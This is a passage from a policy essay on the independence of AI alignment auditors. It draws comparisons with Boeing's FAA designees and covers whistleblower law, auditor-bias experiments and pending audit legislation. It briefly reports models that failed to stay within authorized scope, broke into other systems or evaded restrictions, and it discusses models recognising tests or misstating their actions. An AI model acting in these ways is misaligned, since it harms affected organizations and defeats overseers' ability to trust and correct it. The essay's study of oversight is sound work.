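Korbak also describes a conflict between his duty to inform an outside investigator and his duty to protect his employer's confidential information. His employer decided what he could share. Boeing's unit members were in a similar position when company procedures limited their contact with the FAA. Since 2020 the law has prohibited Boeing from blocking those conversations, but METR has no comparable legal right to speak with an AI developer's staff.

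In-house auditors may have a second, less visible conflict. If they report a fault in an early snapshot of a model and help to correct it, they later have to judge whether their own correction worked. Gomez and colleagues propose a waiting period for internal auditors who have helped to design a control. No one has described this conflict as a problem in alignment audits, so this too is an inference.

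OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside organizations, so it did not withdraw from outside evaluation after the dismissals. Korbak had feared that it might withdraw from evaluation by METR. The agreements give outsiders access but do not make clear what an employee may safely tell them.

### Fear of speaking out

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower law did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. According to Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and growing influence from the company's communications and lobbying staff.

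After the 2026 dismissals, Wang wrote that the message to those who remained was "you could be next, without being told why". Wang is in a dispute with the company, but auditors could become more careful without fully sharing her view.

There is also evidence on the other side. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's criticism of the company, which they probably would not have done if they expected to lose their jobs. OpenAI describes its internal debates on safety as "often spirited and highly critical". But both examples concern people who spoke up, and only a confidential survey, like the one Boeing gave its unit members, could show how many kept quiet.

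The law protects AI employees less than it protects aircraft workers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it sets the threshold for protecting safety disclosures at catastrophic risks, those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed who is eligible for protection.

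That threshold suits an alignment auditor less well than it suits someone who has found a model capable of causing a disaster. An auditor who thinks testing a model requires six weeks, but is told to finish in three, cannot show that the model is catastrophically dangerous, because the tests that might have shown it have not taken place. A Boeing engineer in the same position could at least point to a certification rule that the company had not met.

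Connecticut has also adopted whistleblower protections and rules on reporting risks inside companies, according to Tam's *United States*. Most other state laws protect only people who report violations of the law, and no federal statute specifically covers AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

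The bill would help an auditor who had found a specific danger, but it might not help one who believed only that an audit was too shallow to find dangers, unless it also protected reports of interference with the audit. In aviation, interference is an offence under the 2020 Act whether or not the aircraft is unsafe.

### Loyalty to the mission

Unit members at Boeing trusted their colleagues, and designees were proud of their appointments. Some AI researchers have a stronger reason for loyalty, because they believe the world is safer if their company succeeds. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but think no one else will act responsibly, so they feel they must build the technology themselves. He thought many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks. His post appears in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

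An auditor who holds this belief may hesitate to report an adverse finding even if pay is not a concern. If delaying the company's model lets a more reckless competitor get ahead, leniency can look like the safer choice. Boeing's engineers had no reason to think that delaying the 737 MAX would make flying more dangerous.

The same convictions can also make auditors stricter, since many people join safety teams because they fear the technology. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his return. Kokotajlo, Leike, Aschenbrenner and another colleague known for his concerns about safety appear not to have signed, according to Transformer, although Leike did call on the board to resign. Those who signed may have been protecting their equity as well as the mission. Safety staff may therefore be less likely than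 others to side with management. But those who disagree most strongly also tend to leave, as all four had by May 2024, so the auditors who remain may be those who most readily accept the company's reasoning.

### When the companies stopped

According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its main model, in September 2026. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. If the report is right, in-house tests of the kind alignment auditors run stopped a commercial product. Boeing, by contrast, made only minor adjustments when a unit member raised the repeated activation of MCAS.

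The developers also paused other work that summer. Axios reported that OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks in August, and the Associated Press reported that it paused training of its latest models in September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. Fortune reported that both companies had paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

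These pauses are weaker evidence about auditors than the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, because they were responses to incidents in which models had already broken into other organizations' systems or tried to get around their restrictions. An auditor's independence matters most before an incident. Pausing evaluations is also different from pausing development, and could leave auditors with fewer results.

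The record is selective too. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the summer's failures only because the companies disclosed them. This is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face's own security team had noticed the attack, but the point applies well to audits. A shelved model makes news, while a model released over an auditor's objection looks like any other release unless someone discloses the objection. The GPT-6.1 Astra case therefore shows that an adverse result can stop a release, but not how often one fails to.

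No outside rule compelled OpenAI to shelve the model, so the decision depended on its leaders' judgement at the time. They already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, which made it easier to wait than it would have been for a company with nothing to sell. Voluntary restraints can also change quickly, as Anthropic's removal of its pledge shows, and a company can avoid breaking its promises by withdrawing those that become too burdensome.

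A binding pledge would also put pressure on auditors. If a finding of inadequate safeguards automatically stopped development, everyone with an interest in continuing would have a reason to influence the finding. Boeing had the same kind of interest in the FAA's decision on pilot training because of its agreement with Southwest Airlines. Anthropic's present policy relieves some of this pressure by leaving the decision to managers, but it also makes auditors easier to ignore. A company that makes a binding pledge therefore needs someone to protect its auditors.

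### How judgement bends without an order

Little of this evidence includes an instruction to change a finding, and investigators did not find many such instructions at Boeing either. Research on accountants suggests why this is not very reassuring. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues reviewed psychological studies in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). They concluded that unconscious bias distorts audits more often than deliberate corruption does, and called the gradual process "moral seduction".

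People who want a particular conclusion notice the evidence for it and examine contrary evidence more critically. Suppose a model misstates what it has done in three of 2,000 test conversations. An alignment auditor could interpret this as deception or confusion, with very different consequences for the release. An auditor who hopes the model is safe may sincerely find confusion more plausible and put less effort into looking for more examples.

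Small concessions also accumulate. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass one year, and the next year must either accept something slightly worse or admit the earlier mistake. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are hiding their past practices together. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.1 with a model it had already deployed could create a mild form of this pressure, because an auditor who objected to a small increase in risk might also have to question the earlier approval.

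People who must justify themselves to someone whose wishes they know also tend to shift towards those wishes, often without noticing. Moore and colleagues found that auditors reason more self-critically when they are accountable to an audience they respect but whose views they cannot guess. An in-house alignment auditor usually knows that the chief executive would like to release the model. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team, which criticizes other teams' assessments, is a better audience, provided that managers do not overrule it. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had a similar internal group, but the firm's senior leaders overruled its advice on Enron. Moore and colleagues therefore wanted legal protection for such groups.

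They also doubted that disclosing a conflict of interest solves the problem. Advice tends to influence readers even when they know it is biased, and advisers may feel freer to slant their advice once they have disclosed their interest. These effects reduce one advantage of AI system cards over the FAA's certificates, which is that readers of a system card know the company wrote it.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested part of the theory on working accountants in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five ambiguous cases, telling half that the company under audit had hired them and the other half that an outside investor had. No one offered the auditors anything for a favourable answer, but those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor.

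In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played buyers and sellers of a company and the agents who advised them. The agents then privately estimated the company's value and earned extra money if they came close to an expert panel's estimate. The panel's estimate was $14 million. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Private estimates did not differ significantly between agents paid a fixed fee and agents paid a share of the proceeds.

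If this holds for alignment auditors, taking away their equity would remove only part of the bias, because working for one side is enough to create some. But the experiment paid people only a few dollars, and a large shareholding might have a stronger effect. The accountants' results also need caution because these accountants were probably unusually wary. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its conviction, and their consent form mentioned auditor bias. The experiment also did not support one of the mechanisms proposed in 2006, that people accept others' biased figures more readily than they would produce their own. Accountants who first worked out their own figures were about as likely to approve the company's as those who did not.

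The evidence was disputed at the time. One critic, Nelson, wanted more data before any reform of auditing, and Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier. The case for collecting data is stronger for AI than it was for accounting, since no one has measured the bias of alignment auditors. They are probably biased, because they are closer to their employer than an accountant is to a client.

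### What a survey of auditors would ask

No AI developer appears to have published a survey of its alignment auditors comparable to Boeing's 2016 survey of unit members. One could exist anyway, since Boeing's became public only through a whistleblower. A useful survey would come from an outside body that kept the answers confidential, and it would include people who had left. It would also report how many people declined to answer, and keep pressure that someone had experienced separate from pressure they thought possible, which the published accounts of Boeing's survey confused. It could ask:

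- In the past year, did anyone ask you to shorten, narrow or stop an audit before you thought it was complete?
- Did you change the severity or wording of a finding after comments from someone responsible for the release?
- Have you dropped a concern because a colleague reassured you, without testing it?
- Who decides your pay and promotion, and does that person also answer for the release date?
- How much of your pay is in equity, and does any of it depend on a release?
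- Have you withheld something from an outside evaluator because you were unsure whether you were allowed to share it?
- If you recommended against a release, what would you expect to happen to the model, and to you?

The question about reassurance would have been the most revealing at Boeing, where unit members raised the right concerns about MCAS and accepted their colleagues' answers. A survey cannot detect bias that people do not notice, but researchers could test for it by adapting the experiment on accountants. They would show auditors identical transcripts, tell half that the transcripts came from their employer's next model and half that they came from a rival's, and compare the ratings.

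The study would need about 115 auditors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the accountants' (29% against 21%), assuming a similar spread of answers. A single developer may not employ that many, so several developers would probably have to take part.

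## Whether outside auditors would do better

Outside auditors do not rely on an AI developer's managers for a salary or a promotion, but they may still rely on the developer for information, permission to publish and fees. To address this, some writers propose a profession of private auditors under public supervision. Others propose that public bodies themselves test AI models for the most dangerous properties.

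### The case for each

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for private auditors. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because developers have good reasons to keep many details confidential and outsiders need expertise to interpret them. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, security testers and possible buyers under strict terms. Auditors of AI developers would get similar access to a model's internal workings, its training process, the company's records and its staff. They would assess the whole company, since a model can do harm inside it even if the model is never released.

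These auditors would need supervision too. The paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of listed American companies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor.

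Stein and colleagues examine how other industries divide the work of developing an audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. Their nine cases include civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where information was sensitive, compliance was costly to check, risks were uncertain and failures could harm third parties.

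Advanced AI has all four features, so Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that require privileged access to a model. Private firms under public oversight could audit a developer's governance and security and run tests that need only the model's answers.

The comparison did not measure results, and official roles don't always show who does most of the daily work. Stein and colleagues class aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps, but the FAA eventually delegated most of the certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing.

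### Knowledge and access

The FAA's engineers did not work for Boeing, yet key FAA staff did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. Auditors who are independent of a company have a reason to report its problems, but their independence doesn't help them discover those problems.

The same thing could happen at an AI developer. Suppose in-house auditors write 40 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive its user, then drop ten because the model seemed to recognize them as tests. An outside auditor who receives the other 30 could repeat every one, confirm the results and never learn that the model may sometimes recognize a test. The auditor would need to know about the ten discarded scenarios, or know enough about the developer's methods to ask about them.

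Private auditors get access by contract, and developers have often set narrow terms, as Anthropic did for METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1. A public body could have a legal right to see documents and question staff, and Stein and colleagues recommend that regulators guarantee access. But a right to see documents helps less if the body doesn't know which documents exist. Congress dealt with this problem in aviation by requiring manufacturers to disclose certain systems to the FAA without being asked.

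Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer but for another employer, have a better chance of learning what nobody has written down. An engineer may mention a doubt over lunch that they would never put in a questionnaire. But evaluators who spend a year beside a developer's staff may come to share the staff's assumptions, much as Boeing's unit members accepted reassurances from colleagues they respected. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI reduce that risk but also limit how much its team can learn.

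Outside auditors also need qualified staff. Freedman and Hadfield argue that enough expertise already exists at METR, Apollo Research, security companies and large audit firms, and that a legal requirement for audits would draw more specialists away from the developers. Many of the best candidates would be former employees of the companies they audit. Requiring them to wait before auditing a former employer protects their independence, but some of their knowledge would go out of date in the meantime, because a developer can release several major models in a year.

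Public bodies have the same recruiting problem and usually pay lower salaries. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies build competence by doing audits themselves. The FAA's experience supports this advice, since the Special Committee saw some FAA engineers turn from technical specialists into managers of systems as the agency delegated more.

### What happened when factories stopped paying their auditors

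The strongest evidence on auditor payment comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomized trial run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat already required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

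The trial covered 473 factories. The researchers left about half under the existing rules and changed the rules for the rest in several ways:

- they assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- other technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine airborne dust and soot). The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%, so the auditors had cleared at least 52 of every 59 offenders, or 88%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited then reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters reduced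 it most.

The lenient auditors in Gujarat were already outsiders, so not working for the companies they audited was not enough to make them honest. The effect in Gujarat was also much larger than in the experiment on American accountants. Those accountants gained nothing from a favourable answer, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could lose a client over an unfavourable report.

The trial is a limited guide to AI. The researchers changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so the result does not show how much each change contributed. Paying auditors from a central fund without repeating their measurements might have achieved less. Audits of AI are also harder to check, because a technician can measure a chimney again but no repeat test can show for certain whether a commercial model is deceptive.

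A regulator could get around the second limit by testing the auditors on models with planted faults, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with their AI auditor. If the auditors cannot tell these models from real ones, the regulator could mix the two and learn how often each auditor misses a planted fault. However, planted faults may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in training.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a similar central fund for AI. Developers would pay in, for instance, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. The article assumes capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion for each of the top companies, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Developers would still control auditors' access, so they could punish a strict auditor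 by answering questions slowly.

### Should developers hire their own verifiers?

Most current proposals instead follow Clark and Hadfield's idea of licensed private regulators. Each developer would hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to check whether the developer manages its risks adequately. The law professor Gabriel Weil objects to this in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He is a fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, which published the essay, and contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

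Weil agrees that private experts are better placed than government to judge AI models, but he thinks competition between them lowers standards if developers can choose the most lenient verifier. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities shopped for favourable ratings.

Supporters of licensing expect the government to withdraw the licence of a lenient verifier. Weil replies that a government able to second-guess verifiers' technical judgments would have much less reason to hire them.

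Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates the risk pays for the resulting harm, so it has a reason to assess the developer accurately and keep monitoring it. It could hire the same specialists a verifier would. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed to know whether electrical equipment was dangerous. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks this works because the buyers are usually the people at risk, whereas an AI model could harm people who never chose to use it.

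Weil concedes that insurance works poorly for extreme catastrophes. No insurer could pay for a disaster costing trillions of dollars, so premiums would not reflect that risk. He would add public oversight of such risks, make insurers liable for false risk assessments, and possibly have all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes.

The nonprofit Fathom, which wrote model legislation for licensed verifiers, had answered the licensing objection six days earlier. Fathom (2026) proposes that the government set one public standard, let verifiers compete on methods and revoke a licence "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field". Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield wrote shortly after Weil's essay that audits by outsiders would create a profession separate from the developers. They also expect these audits to make an insurance market possible, because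 insurers lack a trusted basis for pricing catastrophic AI risk. On this view, Weil's insurers would need verifiers before they could price that risk.

The reply about insurance is a good one, but the reply about licences assumes that a verifier's mistakes become visible in time. Suppose developers release ten models a year. A careful verifier clears models with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and a careless verifier clears models with twice that chance. The chance of at least one disaster in ten years is:

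Careful verifier: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

Careless verifier: 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

The careless verifier would have a clean record in more than four decades out of five, so the government could not wait for failures to identify careless verifiers. It would have to check verifiers' work directly, as the Gujarat trial did. Insurers would have the same problem, because they would collect premiums for years before learning that they had set them too low.

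Insurance also does not solve the problem of missing information, since an insurer working from Boeing's safety assessment would have started with the same gaps as the FAA. The evidence that developers should not choose their own auditors is stronger than the evidence for giving that choice to any particular party.

### What governments and developers have adopted

The table shows the situation in early December 2026. Entries marked "presumably" are inferred from what usually happens when a company has to get an audit.

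| Measure | Status | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Pending, under revision | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer | Commerce Department can revoke the licence; developer can presumably switch |
| California SB 813 | Law; state still has to set criteria | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, whatever the result | State can end the designation; developer can presumably switch |
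| California AB 1405 | Law; registration compulsory from 2029 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | State can remove the auditor from the registry |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; annual audits from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
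| Embedded evaluators | Under way at Anthropic and agreed at OpenAI | Developer | Depends on the agreement | Evaluators' employer; developer can presumably end access |

None of these measures clearly lets a public body or a common fund choose the auditor, which was one of the main changes in Gujarat.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill would require "large" developers to have an independent audit every year, according to BillTrack50. "Very large" developers would have to retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment, with access to unredacted material, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). According to PolicyRisk, a "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months, and the thresholds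 for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

Continuing assessment suits AI better than a yearly visit does, because developers change their models often. But a verifier that depends on one very large client for continuing work has more to lose by displeasing it.

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan outlined revisions that would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). Fathom had asked for earlier intervention of this kind. The revisions would also let stronger state laws survive, whereas the original bill would have blocked new ones. As of November 29, the full text was not yet public (Broadband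 Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

A new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. The sponsors may therefore have to reintroduce theirs in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A rival plan by Representative Pramila Jayapal would give public bodies a much larger role. Developers would need a federal charter, high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. The plan is closer to inspection by a public body than anything in the table, but so far it is only a framework.

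Weil wrote in July that California's SB 813 had failed, but the legislature passed a revised version on August 30, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9. Weil had criticized an earlier text that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met a verifier's standards. Under the enacted version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Developers therefore have much less to gain from finding a lenient verifier, though a favourable audit may still help them in court.

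SB 813 lets a verifier accept market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but a verifier may still hope that a clean report will get it hired again next year. The state can end a verifier's designation over conflicts of interest, dishonest reports or poor work. The law doesn't require any developer to have an audit.

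Under California's AB 1405, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, starting in January 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, and a firm may not assign someone who had major responsibility for the subject at the audited company within the past 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. CalMatters reports that the law also forbids auditors to retaliate against their own whistleblowers. This gives an outside auditor's staff some protection if they report that their firm softened an audit to keep a client.

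The audits these laws regulate cover a company's controls and need not investigate a model's hidden goals. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran the alignment tests it promised without judging whether the tests were any good.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). On September 18 Newsom ordered the state to publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027 rather than January 2028. He also asked for recommendations by November 16 on placing verifiers inside frontier developers, which would turn a voluntary practice into state policy.

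Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with its safeguards for frontier AI, starting in 2028. This is stronger than California's approach because developers cannot decline an audit. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Their support made the law easier to pass, but it also means that companies subject to the audits helped write the requirements.

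On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It has no legal force, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would face only public embarrassment if the dismissal became known.

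Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in a September essay, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Of the six measures, embedding evaluators gives outsiders the deepest access so far. Because METR still employs its team at Anthropic, Anthropic cannot threaten an evaluator's salary directly. But no law requires either developer to renew the arrangement, and a developer that disliked a report could let it expire and call that a routine decision.

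### An AI designee on the older aviation model

No one has tried an AI version of the DER system, in which the FAA appointed and supervised a manufacturer's certifiers individually. In the following hypothetical example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that already tests models, has the legal powers to run one.

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer has spent three years testing models for deception. The developer nominates her, and the Center reviews her work and has her examine several models with planted faults. It then appoints her personally, rather than a unit of the company, as a designee for tests of deception only. The Center can end her appointment at any time, and one of its advisers follows her work from one model to the next.

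Before the developer trains its next model, it sends the Center a plan for the alignment audit, which lists any tests dropped since the last audit and explains why. The Center itself examines whether the model can tell when it is being tested, because the methods for this are new and the answer affects every other result. It leaves the more routine tests to the designee.

In three of 2,000 test conversations, the model misstates what it has done. The designee suspects deception, but the team that trained the model attributes the errors to confusion, and she comes to agree. An ordinary in-house auditor might then record the three cases as minor and move on. The designee still has to send her adviser the three conversations, her original concern and the team's explanation.

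The adviser has seen a similar pattern at another developer and asks for 500 more conversations in which the model would gain by lying. If the errors appear mostly when lying helps the model, confusion is a poor explanation for them. The designee then signs a finding that goes to the Center, and the developer cannot release the model until the Center has read it.

If the developer wants to move the engineer to another job during the audit, it must explain this to the Center in writing. A manager who pressed her to change the finding would commit an offence whether or not the model was dangerous. Given the dispute over Korbak's contacts with METR, the most valuable protection might be a simple legal right to discuss confidential work with her adviser.

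This arrangement would give the public body some of an insider's knowledge before it could hire enough specialists. It would also prevent a colleague's reassurance from ending the inquiry. But the developer would still pay her, and the experiments on accountants suggest that working for one side is enough to create some bias. Her equity would make this worse unless the law required her to sell it or placed it beyond her control. The developer would still choose whom to nominate, unless engineers could apply directly.

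Staffing would determine whether the adviser could do the job. Suppose the Center appointed 100 designees across all developers. At the FAA's overall ratio of about 5.6 designees to each member of its certification staff, the Center would need 18 people to supervise them. At the ratio in the FAA's Boeing office, about 33 unit members to each employee, it would have three people, who would have little time to notice a pattern across developers.

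Outside auditors could supplement the designee. A common fund could choose and pay a private team to repeat a random sample of her tests. That would copy the checks in Gujarat and give the Center evidence about her strictness that did not come from her employer.

### What would have to exist first

Most of the parts of this system do not exist in the United States, and several would require legislation:

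- **A public body with authority.** It would need the power to appoint and remove designees, obtain documents and delay a release. The federal Center now tests models before release without that authority.
- **A standard for findings.** A designee has to find something more definite than that a model seems safe. An early standard could specify which situations an audit must cover, how many tests it needs and which results require further investigation.
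- **A duty to disclose.** Developers would have to report discarded tests, changes made after an audit and internal disagreements about serious findings.
- **Proof of competence.** Partnership on AI recommends that bodies overseeing the profession regularly assess auditors' skills, keep public registers and publish disciplinary outcomes. Models with planted faults could supply part of the examination.
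- **Protection from the employer.** The law would have to prohibit interference with an audit, limit pay tied to a release and let designees speak to the public body without the company's permission.
- **Enough public staff.** Advisers would need time to follow individual designees and enough practice at auditing models to challenge them.

Testing developers' auditors with planted faults could come first, because researchers already know how to plant faults and developers could let outsiders run the tests without a new law. A legal duty to disclose would take longer but would help private auditors, public testers and designees.
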